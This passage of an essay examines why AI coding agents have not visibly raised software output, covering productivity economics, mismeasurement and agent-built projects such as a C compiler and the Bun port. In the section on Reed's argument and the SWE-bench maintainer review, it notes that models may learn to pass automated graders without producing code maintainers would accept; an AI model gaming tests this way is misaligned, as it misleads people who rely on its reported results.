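The staff were as productive in year 1 as in year 0, but a tenth of their work was missing from measured output. The 15.6% jump in year 3 is just as misleading, because true output rose by only 4%, and even that was the return on an investment the company had already made. Comparing only years 0 and 1 would make the new tools look harmful, and comparing only years 2 and 3 would greatly exaggerate their benefit.

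For the whole economy, and for one kind of investment, the error is

true growth − measured growth = (m − 1) × s × (growth of investment − growth of capital)

where s is measured investment as a share of output, and m is the total value that firms create for each dollar of measured investment. If m is 1, firms are building nothing the statistics miss. If measured AI investment were 1% of output, each dollar came with three uncounted ones (so m = 4), investment grew by 40% a year and the capital stock by 20%, official growth would be 3 × 1% × 20% = 0.6 percentage points too low. Once investment and capital grow at the same rate, the error disappears.

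Brynjolfsson and his co-authors used a similar calculation to ask whether unmeasured investment in AI could explain slow US growth in 2017. Output was about $107 billion lower than it would have been at the earlier growth rate, and firms' measured AI investment was between $26 billion and $39 billion. To explain the gap, firms would have needed between $2.70 and $4.10 of unmeasured investment for every measured dollar. The economists thought this plausible because an earlier study had found that investors valued a dollar of computer investment at up to about $12. But this shows only that unmeasured investment could have been large enough. In a revised version of the paper, they described the effects of AI so far as "small but growing".

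The evidence for the J-curve includes estimates of hidden assets based on stock prices. When a company's market value is higher than its recorded assets can explain, much of the difference is attributed to unrecorded assets. This assumes investors value companies correctly. If they are overexcited about AI, share prices will rise and the estimate will include a large amount of hidden assets that may not exist. So the J-curve can't settle whether claims about AI are inflated, because inflated claims could have produced the evidence for it.

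The dip can also last a long time. After adjusting for computer hardware and software, Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson put US total factor productivity 11.3% above the official level at the end of 2004 and 15.9% above it at the end of 2017. The published version, *The Productivity J-Curve* (2021), kept the 2017 figure. If these estimates are right, official productivity growth was still about 0.3 percentage points a year too low three decades after Solow's remark.

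### What the economic figures show about AI

Daron Acemoglu, an economist at MIT, made one of the best-known low estimates of AI's effect. In *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2025), he multiplied the share of the economy's tasks that AI would affect within ten years by the average cost saving on those tasks:

4.6% × 14.4% ≈ 0.66%

Acemoglu estimated that ten years of AI would raise total factor productivity by about two-thirds of one percent. He assumed that AI could help with about a fifth of tasks and that firms would find it profitable to use it on a little under a quarter of those within the decade, or 4.6% of all tasks. He took his figures for cost savings from experiments with early chat tools.

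Acemoglu therefore assumes a lag, and his estimate depends heavily on it. If firms used AI for every task it could help with, and saved twice as much on each, the same formula would give 5.8%. Demirer and colleagues note that most studies put AI's effect on individual tasks at between 15% and 50%, but most of this evidence comes from autocomplete and chatbots. Acemoglu's method is sensible, but his estimate is for tools that stay roughly as good as they were in 2023.

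Better evidence on chatbots comes from *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025), for which Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard linked surveys of 25,000 workers in Denmark to official records of their pay and hours. The workers were in 11 occupations where chatbots should be useful, including software development. Humlum and Vestergaard report that users saved about 3% of their working time on average. They found no effect on earnings or recorded hours, and could rule out average effects larger than 1%.

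The study is much stronger evidence than a flat chart because it was large enough to detect even small changes. Chatbots very likely hadn't transformed office work in Denmark by 2024. But employers don't have to raise a worker's pay because a chatbot saves that worker an hour a week, and the study ended before most developers had used an agent.

The newest US figures look stronger. On 8 December 2026, the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026) reported that output per hour outside farming grew at an annual rate of 4.9% in the third quarter, the fastest since 2020. Output rose while hours worked stayed the same. Quarterly figures are volatile, as Mutikani (2026) points out in *US third-quarter worker productivity revised sharply higher*. Mutikani also reports that economists and policymakers expect spending on AI to raise productivity significantly, but that forecast does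 not explain this quarter's growth.

Over the whole year, productivity rose by 2.4%, close to the average of 2.2% since 1947. Growth since late 2019 has averaged 2.3% a year, compared with 1.5% in the previous business cycle. That period begins three years before ChatGPT came out, so AI can't have caused all of the improvement.

A huge change in software development could easily be invisible in these numbers. Suppose that software development accounts for 2% of the economy (an invented figure) and that agents make developers 50% more productive over two years. National output would rise by 1%, or half a percentage point a year. For comparison, *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent* put the year's growth at 2.1% in November, and the bureau raised that estimate by 0.3 points a month later. Brynjolfsson's arithmetic from 1993 still applies. An ordinary year or a single excellent quarter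 is therefore weak evidence for either critics or enthusiasts of AI.

### Two opposite forecasts

People who agree that output lags capability can still disagree about what happens next. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI will transform the economy over decades, as electricity did, because people, firms and institutions take a long time to adapt. On this view, even very capable agents don't imply that rapid economic change is near.

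Forecasters with short timelines reply that AI research doesn't have to wait for the rest of the economy. An AI company can put a new agent to work on its own research as soon as the agent is good enough, without persuading a bank or hospital to reorganise. If the agent helps build a better one, which then helps build the next, capability could rise enormously before most firms have changed how they work. *The Goodhart Singularity* (Reed, 2026), which describes this position and argues against it, cites the *AI 2027* scenario, in which full automation of coding leads within a year to systems "vastly better than the best humans at every cognitive task".

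A slow-changing software market is likely under both forecasts, so we can't use it to tell which is right. They differ mainly on whether AI has to spread through the economy before it can become much more capable.

Reed thinks it does. He argues that AI systems become good at what they can practise, and that most jobs offer nothing suitable to practise on. The internet is full of advice about running a company but has very few step-by-step records of anyone doing it. Simulating the job doesn't solve the problem, because the result often depends on what customers want, and nobody knows that until customers face a real choice. AI researchers working in isolation would have to rely on tests, and models might learn to pass those without becoming more useful. For example, Reed says software maintainers would reject almost half of the solutions that automatic graders accept on SWE-bench, a popular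 coding benchmark.

But Reed makes an exception for coding. People have put the code itself online, not just descriptions of the work, so models have had plenty to learn from. His argument therefore gives little reason to expect agents to stop improving at specified programming tasks, but more reason to doubt that this training will teach them what small restaurants will pay for. If Reed is right, the task claim could come true years before the product claim, and higher scores on coding benchmarks would be little help in predicting how many years.

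Reed admits that part of his case is a guess. He also says AI companies could enter other industries themselves to get the experience their models lack, though he expects this to be slow and expensive. The speed matters a lot, because if a few well-chosen businesses could provide enough experience, a company wouldn't need the whole economy to adopt its agents.

### How long a lag can last

A lag can explain any missing output if nobody says how long it should last. Suppose a true claim has a one-in-40 chance of producing visible results in any year, which roughly matches the 40 years between the first factory motors and the surge of the 1920s. The chance of seeing no results for four years is then 0.975⁴, or 90%, so their absence is almost no evidence against the claim. But Brynjolfsson reported in 1993 that the strongest effects of computers on firms' organisation took two to three years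 to appear. A one-in-three chance each year is closer to that delay and gives only a 20% chance of four years without results. If a false claim would never produce results, those four years would cut the odds that the claim is true by a factor of five.

The 40-year version is almost impossible to refute, but it implies only a 10% chance of visible results within four years, so anyone who holds it should be surprised if a surge comes early. They can't use the long delay to explain the missing software of 2025 and then claim to have expected a boom in 2027.

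How long output lags capability for agents probably depends on who is using them. Factory owners switching to electricity had to replace buildings and wait for cheap power. A programmer working alone can change how she works in an afternoon, and a new company has no old processes to abandon, but a large bank has many. If lag is the main explanation, new software should come first from individuals and start-ups, and only later from big organisations. The increases in Show HN posts and Steam games fit this pattern, though mediocre agents could also have caused them.

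Big organisations provide a better test, because some will reorganise sooner than others. On the lag view, a company that hands out AI subscriptions and changes nothing else is like the mill that put an electric motor on its old shaft, and we shouldn't expect much from it. A company that has rebuilt its planning, testing and review around agents should do better. If the reorganised companies still release no more useful software than the others after two or three years, lag will be a poor explanation, even if most of the economy has barely begun to reorganise.

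The hardest problem is that the tools keep changing. Brynjolfsson observed in 1993 that computers were developing too fast for good practice to spread before the next technology replaced them. Developers may now have a similar problem with AI tools. This could lengthen the lag, but it could also let people explain away low output indefinitely by restarting the expected lag at every release.

A fairer rule is to pick one generation of tools and measure the lag from its release. Fowler's turning point, the release of Opus 4.5 in November 2025, is a reasonable place to start. Adding Brynjolfsson's two to three years gives a deadline between late 2027 and late 2028, though individuals and start-ups should produce valuable software well before then. If such software from that generation of agents is still hard to find at the deadline, defenders of those agents will need an explanation other than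 lag, however well the newest models do on benchmarks.

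## The view that the output exists but the usual counts miss it

Some defenders of agents see no need to wait until 2028, because they think the missing software already exists where nobody counts it. This is the mismeasurement explanation from Brynjolfsson's 1993 list. It is plausible for agents, since companies keep most of their code private and people don't publish every small tool they make. But the claim needs a test, because anyone can say that output is hidden. Economists developed one in the 2010s, when US productivity growth slowed just as smartphones and free online services were spreading.

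### Testing a claim about hidden output

US output per hour grew by 2.8% a year from 1995 to 2004, but by only 1.3% a year from 2005 to 2015. Some commentators thought the slowdown was an illusion. Gross domestic product (GDP) values goods and services at their market price, so it leaves out most of the benefit of search engines, maps and social networks, which people use for free. In *Challenges to Mismeasurement Explanations for the US Productivity Slowdown*, Syverson (2017) asked whether the uncounted benefit could be large enough to explain the slowdown.

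He first worked out how much output was missing. In the longer working paper, Syverson (2016) estimated cautiously that productivity growth had fallen by 0.324 percentage points a quarter. Over the 43 quarters to the third quarter of 2015, that compounds to

1.00324⁴³ ≈ 1.15

Without the slowdown, GDP would have been 15% higher, a difference of $2.7 trillion a year, which the published article raised to at least $3 trillion. If mismeasurement explained the whole slowdown, the $2.7 trillion estimate would mean that the average American was getting $8,400 a year in benefits that hadn't existed in 2004 and that GDP didn't include.

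Syverson then collected estimates of consumer surplus, the difference between what people are willing to pay for something and what they do pay. Studies of broadband demand implied a surplus of between $17 billion and $132 billion in 2015. Another method, which values the time people spend online, gave a much larger figure. Syverson made this second estimate as large as he reasonably could by valuing all of the average person's 10.8 daily leisure hours at the average after-tax wage. The result was $842 billion, still less than a third of the missing output.

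He also looked at the industries that should have been producing the hidden benefits, including computer manufacturing, software, media and telecoms. By official figures, they had grown by 64% since 2004. If they had also produced the missing $2.7 trillion, they would have been almost five times their 2004 size. Productivity had slowed in 29 of the 30 countries he examined, and he found no sign that the slowdown was worse where more homes had broadband or where technology industries were larger.

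In *Does the United States Have a Productivity Slowdown or a Measurement Problem?*, Byrne, Fernald and Reinsdorf (2016) corrected the statistics. They pointed out that even a large error can't explain a slowdown unless the error has grown. Official figures understated improvements in computer hardware both before and after 2004, but the US made more of that hardware in the earlier period. Correcting the error therefore added more to growth before 2004 than after, which made the slowdown in output per hour slightly larger.

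Byrne and his co-authors also argued that free online services mostly improve people's leisure, much as playing soccer with their children does. The benefit is real, but it doesn't mean businesses are producing more per hour.

Syverson's later work on the J-curve doesn't contradict this, because it concerns new processes inside firms, not free services for consumers. He also thought computers could raise productivity further. The American Economic Association's *Is digital "dark matter" skewing our GDP statistics?* (2017) quotes him comparing them with electricity, which raised productivity in two waves, and saying that "we haven't hit our second wave yet".

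### How much agent output would have to be hidden

The same method works for agents. Tenfold gains for 14% of developers would have raised total output to 2.26 times its earlier level, but Judge found public releases flat. How much private software would close that gap depends on how much was private to begin with. heise's *GitHub* reports that private repositories (projects that only invited people can see) hold about 82% of the code on the site, so suppose that 82 of every 100 units of software were private. For the total to reach 226 while public output stayed at 18, private output would have had to rise from 82 to 208.

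More generally,

true growth = visible growth × (old visible share / new visible share)

In this example, the visible share would have fallen from 18% to 8%. If private and public output grow at the same rate, counting public output gives the right growth rate, so pointing out that most software is private isn't enough. Defenders of agents need a reason why hidden output would have grown much faster than public output, and they have one for only some of the places where output could be hidden.

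### Private repositories and software inside companies

Demirer and colleagues relied mainly on public repositories, where agents leave traces such as a Claude Code configuration file or a pull request opened by the agent. Such data omit anyone who uses agents only on private code. The economists used some of GitHub's internal figures to check how much they were missing. They found that in November 2025, public traces identified only 24.2% of the people using autonomous agents but captured 72.9% of those people's activity.

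The identified users did 72.9% of their autonomous-agent work in public, but that figure doesn't cover the other three-quarters of users. If those users were just as active, public traces captured only 0.242 × 0.729, or about 18%, of all autonomous-agent activity. For public traces to capture even half of it, the identified users would have had to be about seven times as active as the rest.

Public data therefore probably miss most of what autonomous agents do. They may still give a fair estimate of how much an agent helps each developer, if the developers missing from the data are similar to those in it. If they aren't, the estimate could be too high or too low. Company developers might gain less because they have more review to get through, or more because they use agents all day.

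Total coding activity has clearly risen, whatever share of it is public. *GitHub Universe* (Constantin, 2026) reports that GitHub counted 17.9 billion pushes (uploads of saved changes) in a year, more than in 2024 and 2025 combined. But an increase in pushes does not necessarily mean that more products were released.

The uncounted output could more plausibly be software that companies write only for their own use. Demirer and colleagues say that their data don't cover it, and it may well have grown faster than public software. A scheduling tool for a team of ten was rarely worth a month of a developer's time, but it may well be worth an afternoon with an agent, and the company has no reason to publish it. National statistics won't show much of this growth either, because US statisticians value the software that firms write for themselves largely by what it cost to make. A tool that took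 an afternoon counts for less than one that took a month, even if it is just as useful.

So the usual counts are too low for internal software, possibly by a lot. But if that software is useful to the company, its effects should eventually show up as higher sales or lower spending.

### Tools that people make for themselves

People also use agents to write software for a single job, such as a script that renames 2,000 photographs, and then throw it away. Many of these people aren't programmers. The usual counts miss this software almost entirely, and Demirer and colleagues deliberately left out Replit and Lovable, two tools aimed mainly at non-developers.

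Anthropic, which makes Claude Code, has published some of the best evidence on these users. Its *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) used a model to analyze about 400,000 Claude Code sessions run by about 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. The model inferred people's occupations from clues such as file names, which was possible in about 70% of sessions, and assessed whether each session had achieved its goal. A session counted as a "verified success" only if there was also firm evidence, such as passing tests, a matching commit or the user's explicit confirmation.

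People in software-related jobs had a verified success in 30% of their sessions, compared with 26% for people in other jobs. In sessions that produced code, the rates were 34% and 29%, and managers did slightly better than software engineers. Knowledge of the problem mattered more than occupation. People the model rated as novices at the task succeeded 15% of the time, compared with 28% to 33% for those it rated intermediate or better.

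If these figures are roughly right, many people who are not counted as developers are now completing small programming jobs. Most of them probably wrote little software before, so their uncounted output could easily have grown faster than the output that is counted. But non-programmers who choose to use a coding agent are unlikely to be typical of their professions, and they may give it easier problems.

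Anthropic sells Claude Code, so it has an interest in showing that almost anyone can use it. One of its own models did the judging, and the company couldn't see whether anyone used the code afterwards. However, it reported a verified success rate below one in three, which does little to promote the product. The study also leaves out automated use of the agent, which Anthropic describes as a substantial share of activity.

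Anthropic estimated the value of the sessions by what similar work would cost on a freelance marketplace, using real job postings as a guide. The average estimate rose by 27% in seven months. Anthropic uses these prices mainly to compare tasks over time and warns against taking the dollar amounts literally.

Adding up the prices freelancers would charge would probably exaggerate the benefit. Suppose a freelancer would charge $300 for a script, and the user never thought one worth ordering. Ignoring the trouble of hiring someone, the script must be worth less than $300 to her. If the value of such scripts is spread evenly between zero and $300, the average is $150, so the freelance prices would be twice the true benefit.

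Syverson's question is then how many scripts people would need to make. If each script is worth $150, about 13 million people would have to make one every week to produce $100 billion of hidden value a year, which is well under 1% of US output. That may be possible within a few years, but it is hard to believe it happened in 2025. Personal tools could therefore explain very little of the gap, even if they are worth a great deal to the people who make them.

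### Agent work under a person's name

Agents usually sign their commits, but a developer can turn the signature off. Robbes, Matricon and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Very Much!*, searched nearly 12,800 GitHub projects created after August 2025 for signs of agents and found them in about 72%, compared with 26% of older projects. They suspect that agents also wrote many of the commits in the new projects that show no sign of an agent. The median commit of this kind added 29 lines of code, compared with 10 in the older projects, where the median agent-assisted commit added 30. They find it implausible that people suddenly began writing commits three times as long.

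GitHub's pull request figures are consistent with this view. EconoTimes' *More Than 40% of September GitHub Pull Requests* (2026) reports that 110 million pull requests in September began with an agent's draft, about six times as many as in March, and that their share of all pull requests rose from 17% to just over 40%. Those figures imply that the number of other pull requests also rose, from roughly 90 million to about 160 million.

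Some of that increase is probably unsigned agent work, though people may also be opening more pull requests because agents help them write code faster.

On the other hand, Robbes and colleagues may overestimate how common agents are in new projects generally, because they included only projects with at least 100 commits and 5,000 lines of code. A project a few months old is more likely to reach that size if agents are writing it.

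An agent's commit that is credited to someone else still appears in every count of software. Misattribution can therefore hide how much of the existing software agents wrote, but it can't explain why there isn't more software. It matters mainly to people searching for products that agents built, who may find one and not recognise it.

### Quality, maintenance and leisure

A team can also use agents to fix bugs, speed up slow pages and replace ageing code without releasing anything new. In Anthropic's sample, 25% of sessions were for building something new, 26% for fixing things, 17% for running and deploying software, and 5% for testing code or coordinating automated work. The last three categories make up nearly half of the sessions and would add nothing to a count of new apps.

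This makes new releases a poor measure of what agents contribute, and the counts are again too low. But developers spent much of their time on maintenance before agents arrived, so maintenance can explain flat releases only if agents increased it much more than new development. Large improvements should also be noticeable to users, and Ruthenis's original complaint was that he hadn't noticed any.

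Developers may also take the gain as free time, finishing the same work earlier and telling nobody. This could explain why modest gains don't show up in the counts, but not the spectacular gains that critics were asking about. A developer who becomes 25% more productive and does the same amount of work frees eight hours of a 40-hour week, which might go unnoticed, especially when working from home. One who becomes five times as productive frees 32 hours. A few people could hide that from their employers, but a large share of the profession couldn't.

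### Traces that hidden output should leave

Critics can fairly object that a defender of agents can always name another place where output might go uncounted. The defender can answer by predicting what else that output should change, and then checking whether it has changed.

Syverson did this for free online services. If companies were paying people to make products that they then gave away, the wages would count towards national income but the products would be missing from GDP, so income should have been higher than output. Income was higher, by an average of 0.4% of GDP a year after 2004. But the gap had appeared in 1998, during the productivity boom, and it came from unusually high profits rather than wages, which doesn't fit the mismeasurement explanation.

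For agents, one such trace would be cancelled software subscriptions. Companies that build their own tools would probably stop paying for similar ones, starting with simple products such as form builders and dashboards, and be slower to drop payroll or accounting systems, where mistakes are expensive. If companies cancelled all kinds of software equally, an ordinary budget cut would be a better explanation.

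Hiring is harder to interpret. A company that needs fewer people to produce the same software may hire fewer developers, but cheaper software may also lead it to start more projects and hire more. A shift in hiring from developers who do routine coding to people who know the business and can direct agents would be more informative.

Revenue is the trace with the most data so far. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, calls it his favourite "benchmark" because it is the hardest to game. By his figures, the revenue of the leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing at a rate of eightfold a year in early 2026. Customers are presumably spending this much more because they think they are getting value from the products.

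Todd argues that prices are more likely to understate the value of AI than overstate it, because competition from freely available models keeps prices low. He estimates that an agent can do an hour-long coding task for about 30 cents, while a person would cost $30. At those rates, a dollar spent on agents could replace up to $100 of paid work, although people will also give agents many jobs they would never have paid a person $30 to do.

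Revenue is imperfect evidence about software, however. It includes spending on chatbots and other uses besides writing software. Customers who pay by the token also pay for an agent's failed attempts, so an agent that fails repeatedly can bring in more revenue than one that succeeds immediately. Some of the spending may also be an example of the mismanagement on Brynjolfsson's list. Spending that customers renew after a year or two is better evidence than a first purchase, because by then they have had time to judge what they bought.

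One way to combine these traces is to compare companies, as Syverson compared countries. If agents are producing valuable software inside companies, the companies that use them most should cancel more subscriptions, or earn more per employee, than similar companies that use them little. If heavy users keep paying for agents for two or three years and still look no different from their competitors, wasted spending will be a better explanation than hidden output.

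## How much agents complete without human direction

Reports of large agent projects often stress that no person wrote any of the code. The claim that agents built a product also depends on who made the decisions, mainly on who chose the goal, wrote the specification (the description of what the program must do), supplied the tests, reviewed the work, and found the users.

The amount of human direction can differ a lot within one project. An agent might write code unsupervised for two weeks, but work from a goal, a specification and tests that people provided.

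### Four large projects

In early 2026 Nicholas Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, set 16 copies of Opus 4.6 to work on a C compiler, a program that translates code written in the C language into instructions a processor can run. *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* explains that each agent ran in an endless loop. It claimed a task by creating a small text file, did the task, merged the result with the other agents' work and started again in a fresh session. No agent was in charge, and each picked whatever seemed the obvious next job. The finished compiler can build the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, and passes 99% of most compiler test suites.

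Carlini put most of his effort into the environment the agents worked in. He collected test suites, wrote build scripts, watched for recurring mistakes and added tests to catch them. When the agents reached the Linux kernel, all 16 ran into the same bug and overwrote each other's fixes. He solved this by compiling most of the kernel with GCC, a long-established free compiler, and only a random selection of files with the new one. If the kernel then failed to run, the fault had to be in the files compiled with the new compiler, so each agent could look for a different bug. This ingenious solution came from a person and depended on a good compiler already existing.

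The compiler also has serious limits. It relies on GCC for one stage of starting Linux on ordinary PC processors, and the programs it produces run less efficiently than those GCC produces with all optimisations switched off. Towards the end of the project, new features kept breaking old ones, and Carlini tried hard to fix several of the remaining problems but did not fully succeed. Chris Lattner, who created some of the most widely used compiler software, reviewed the code. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) writes in his blog post *The Claude C Compiler* that Lattner was generally impressed, but concluded that automating implementation makes design and stewardship more important.

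FastRender is a web browser built by agents at Cursor, a company that makes an AI code editor. Lin reports in *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* that hundreds of agents wrote more than a million lines of code in close to a week. Cursor had first let the agents coordinate as equals, but they made small, safe changes and avoided hard problems. It then split them into planners, which created tasks, and workers, which carried them out. Fortune (2026) described the project as a week of work "without any human intervention".

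Two days after Cursor's announcement, the pseudonymous developer embedding-shapes tried to compile the browser, FastRender, and got 34 errors. *Cursor's latest "browser experiment" implied success without evidence* (embedding-shapes, 2026) reports that none of the 100 earlier commits checked compiled cleanly, but concedes that Cursor never said the browser worked. It did run soon afterwards, when Willison (2026) tried it and took screenshots, as he describes in *Wilson Lin on FastRender*. Lin told him that a browser had made a good test because it was so well specified, and that Cursor never meant this one for production. FastRender is good evidence that agents can keep working on one project for a week, but much weaker evidence that they can finish one.

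Cursor's less famous experiments may be better evidence of how well agents do useful work. Agents spent over three weeks moving the company's own editor from one interface framework to another. The result passed early automated checks, but Lin writes that it still needed careful review. Another agent made video rendering in a forthcoming product 25 times faster, and the company merged that code.

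The port of Bun is the strongest of the four cases because many people use the result. Bun is a tool for running JavaScript programs, with more than 22 million downloads a month. Its creator, Jarred Sumner, wanted to port (translate) it from the programming language Zig to Rust because Rust's compiler rejects many of the memory errors that had been crashing Bun. Sumner (2026) discloses in *Rewriting Bun in Rust* that he works at Anthropic and used an early version of its Fable 5 model.

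Sumner spent about three hours working out translation rules with the model, tried them on three files, then started on all 1,448. Within about two minutes the agents were disrupting one another's unsaved work, so he banned the commands responsible. The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun's rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* reports that the translation took about two days and that fixing some 1,600 compiler errors took another 12 hours. At least two other copies of the model reviewed every change, with instructions to assume that the code was wrong. For most of the 11 days, Sumner read the outputs and, when something went wrong, changed the agents' instructions instead of correcting the code by hand.

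He could work this way because Bun already had a test suite of more than a million checks. The suite was written in TypeScript, not Zig, so it worked equally well on the old and new versions. Willison (2026), in *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, identifies this as an important reason for the port's success. The tests still missed 19 bugs that the port introduced, several of which came from code that looks the same in Zig and Rust but behaves differently. Sumner says that his team has fixed all 19 and that the new version also removes 128 older bugs. Repeating one job 2,000 times used to take 6.7 gigabytes of memory and now takes 0.6.

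Claude Code has run on the port since June 2026. Willison (2026) reports that startup became 10% faster on Linux but that otherwise "barely anyone noticed", which is a good result for a port.

GitHub's port of the software that runs its Copilot agent was slower and more conventional. According to InfoQ's *Github Migrates Copilot Runtime to Rust with AI-Assisted Rewrite* (2026), it took about 14.5 weeks and 128 pull requests, with automated tests and human review, while the team kept releasing new versions. Toub (2026) says in *Migrating the GitHub Copilot runtime to Rust, using Copilot* that a rewrite of this size wasn't affordable before agents.

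In *GitHub Copilot Runtime Rust Migration*, Jovanović (2026) questions headlines that credited the port to one engineer and $120,000 worth of tokens. The token bill leaves out a lot of labour. If a reviewer could read 400 lines an hour (an invented but generous figure), reading all 800,000 lines once would take 2,000 hours, or three to four people working full-time for the whole 14.5 weeks. Either GitHub spent far more on people than the headlines suggest, or nobody read much of the code closely.

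| | C compiler | FastRender | Bun port | Copilot port |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Size | 100,000 lines | Over 1 million lines | 535,496 lines of Zig to translate | Over 800,000 lines of Rust |
| Time | 2 weeks | About 1 week | 11 days | About 14.5 weeks |
| Model cost | Just under $20,000 | Unknown | About $165,000 | About $120,000 |
| Who chose the goal | Carlini | Cursor | Sumner | GitHub |
| Specification | The C language and GCC's behaviour | Web standards | The old program | The old program |
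| Tests | Existing suites and Carlini's additions | Unclear; builds were failing at launch | Bun's existing suite | Automated tests |
| Review | Agents, with Carlini watching for patterns | Mostly agents | Agents, with Sumner monitoring | People, for each pull request |
| Users | None sought | None sought | Bun's existing users | Copilot's existing users |

In all four projects, people chose the goal, and a detailed description of the right answer existed before the agents began. None of the agents had to find a user. But they did nearly all the implementation, and in the first two projects they also decided how to divide it up. That is far more than autocomplete or a chat assistant could do. In the three projects with a known cost, model use cost only 15 to 31 cents per line of code.

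Time savings are harder to estimate. Sumner thinks the port would have taken three engineers who knew the code about a year, but he adds that his team would never have done it, so nobody saved that time. The same is true of Searls's three-hour project.

### Why copies suit agents

One explanation for all the ports and clones is that agents do much better when they can check their own work. *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, from the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research, makes this argument in detail for software engineering (SWE). An agent can write a large set of tests, try something, see what fails and try again. It may make many bad decisions, but few ruin the result, because the tests keep exposing them.

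A simple model shows how much this matters. Suppose a project takes n steps, the agent gets each step wrong with probability e, and it catches and repairs a share d of its mistakes. If one surviving mistake is enough to ruin the project, then

P(success) = (1 − e(1 − d))^n

Suppose an agent makes a mistake on 1% of the steps in a 1,000-step task, and any mistake it doesn't catch makes the task fail. If it catches none of its mistakes, it succeeds about once in 23,000 attempts. At the same error rate, it succeeds less than 1% of the time if it catches half of them, and 90% of the time if it catches 99%. Real projects can tolerate some mistakes, so this calculation exaggerates the effect, but it shows how a fallible agent can finish an enormous job when the tests are good and fail at a much smaller one when they aren't.

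A port is close to the ideal case for working without human direction, because anyone unsure how the new program should behave can run the old one. A clone of a browser or compiler is nearly as good, because it has a published standard to follow. But if an agent adds a loyalty scheme to its product for small restaurants and the owners don't want one, the code can still pass every test. The mistake comes to light only when owners decline to pay, which may take months, and by then the agent may have built much more on top of it.

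How easily an agent can check the result matters more than whether the result is new. A faster video renderer can be new and still easy to measure, and AI has proved new mathematical theorems, which a program can check. Copying the feel of a well-loved game would be hard, even though the original is available.

Redwood Research estimated that, in March 2026, the 50% time horizon for software tasks that were easy to check and needed no new ideas was between a month and several years, around 20 times the horizon on METR's tasks. It thought the horizon at 90% reliability was much shorter. These estimates draw on several large experiments, but they are one researcher's judgements, not measurements like METR's.

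In two cases, agents attempted software projects that would have taken people three to 30 years of work. The researcher spent an hour or two writing guidance and sometimes reminded the agents of their priorities or told them to keep going. The agents completed what looked like three to 12 months of useful work. One program seemed to rival a large commercial product in some respects, though it had bugs, missing features and poor code. But when the same system tried to improve an AI method that people had already optimised well, it made only a few days' progress, or slightly more than a week's. It spent most of its time on small adjustments and wasn't good at finding ideas or choosing between them.

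The contrast is useful because the models and setup were much the same in each case. Redwood Research doesn't name the software projects, so nobody else can check how good the results were. It expects agents' "taste" and "judgment" to improve more slowly than their general ability to carry out tasks. If that is right, agents could soon port almost anything and still be poor at deciding what to make.

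### How people use agents from day to day

Companies publish their most impressive projects, so these are weak evidence of typical use. Public code on GitHub shows a wider range of use. In *Agentic Much?*, Robbes, Matricon and colleagues (2026) searched 128,018 projects for traces of agents. They estimated that 22% to 29% had used a coding agent by February 2026, about a year after the tools became popular.

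New projects are more likely to use agents, and they use them for a larger share of their commits. In their later study, Robbes and colleagues found that 41% of the new projects whose commits they graded had an agent's help with more than a fifth of their commits, about twice the share among older projects. Many of the new projects are tools for AI agents. People who don't use coding agents could easily miss this category of software, and might not consider it valuable if they found it.

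These traces show that an agent took part, but researchers have to see the conversations to learn how much direction it needed. For *SWE-chat*, Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues (2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions from developers who had agreed to record their work with agents in public projects. In 41% of the sessions, the agent wrote practically all the code that the developer committed, and this share has risen from under 20% in February to more than half in recent months. In 25% of the sessions, the agent wrote none of the committed code and mostly explained code, looked for bugs or ran commands.

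Developers still directed the agent when it was writing everything. They interrupted or objected after about half of their prompts, just as often as in other sessions. An average session had about 13 prompts, so a typical developer may have corrected the agent around six times. Agents stopped to ask a question only about 3% of the time. The median stretch of unsupervised work lasted about 20 seconds, and only one in a thousand lasted 55 minutes or more.

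People also throw away much of what agents write. Baumann and colleagues found 59% of agent-written code survived into a commit. The developer deleted most of the rest, and the agent replaced some. This may not be a bad result, because code now takes little effort to produce and people discard plenty of their own drafts. When the agent wrote all the code, 65% survived, which could mean the code was better or the developer checked it less carefully. The second explanation would be worrying, because those commits introduced almost four times as many security weaknesses per line as commits containing only human code.

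The developers in this sample chose to install a logging tool and publish their sessions, so they are probably more enthusiastic about agents than most. The data also leave out sessions that were never published. Still, they are among the best evidence on what "the agent wrote all of it" means in practice. They show that even then, someone who knew what they wanted was usually reading the output and asking for changes.

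### Whether the code is good enough to keep

Passing a project's tests is easier than satisfying its maintainers, the people who decide which changes go into it. METR measured the difference on SWE-bench, the benchmark Reed cites, and published the results in March 2026. Maintainers of projects in the benchmark reviewed close to 300 agent-written changes and said whether they would merge them. They would have rejected about half of the changes that passed the tests, which agrees with Reed's figure. METR also had them review human-written changes that the projects had accepted, and adjusted the results for how often they rejected those, to account for fussy or inconsistent reviewing.

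This is strong evidence that benchmark scores overstate how much agent work is ready to use. It is weaker evidence about what agents can do with a little help, because the agents could not respond to the maintainers' comments as a human contributor normally would. The newest agents dated from late 2025, so the share of work that is ready to use may have changed a good deal since.

Xia and Miller (2026), in *Do These Violent Delights Have Violent Ends?*, followed code in 182 public projects from May 2025 to May 2026, tracking each new line until someone changed or deleted it. If agents' code were generally bad, people should have had to replace it sooner than human code. Agents' code was changed or deleted at an estimated 11% higher rate, but the difference was not statistically significant (the 95% confidence interval ran from 15% lower to 45% higher).

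Agents' lines of code needed corrections at a rate 49% higher than people's, mostly because of bugs. Within 180 days of merging, bug fixes had changed 4.0% of agents' lines and 2.7% of people's, a modest gap in absolute terms. Agents made nearly half of the fixes to agents' code, but people had to make the rest.

The rate at which agents' code needed changing, relative to human code, rose by about 6% for every ten-percentage-point increase in the share of changes that a project merged without review. This is consistent with reviewers catching many of agents' mistakes, but projects that skip more reviews may also differ in other ways, and the six project characteristics that Xia and Miller tested explained only 6% of the variation between projects. Some of the "human" code was probably also AI-assisted, which would make the two groups look more alike than they are.

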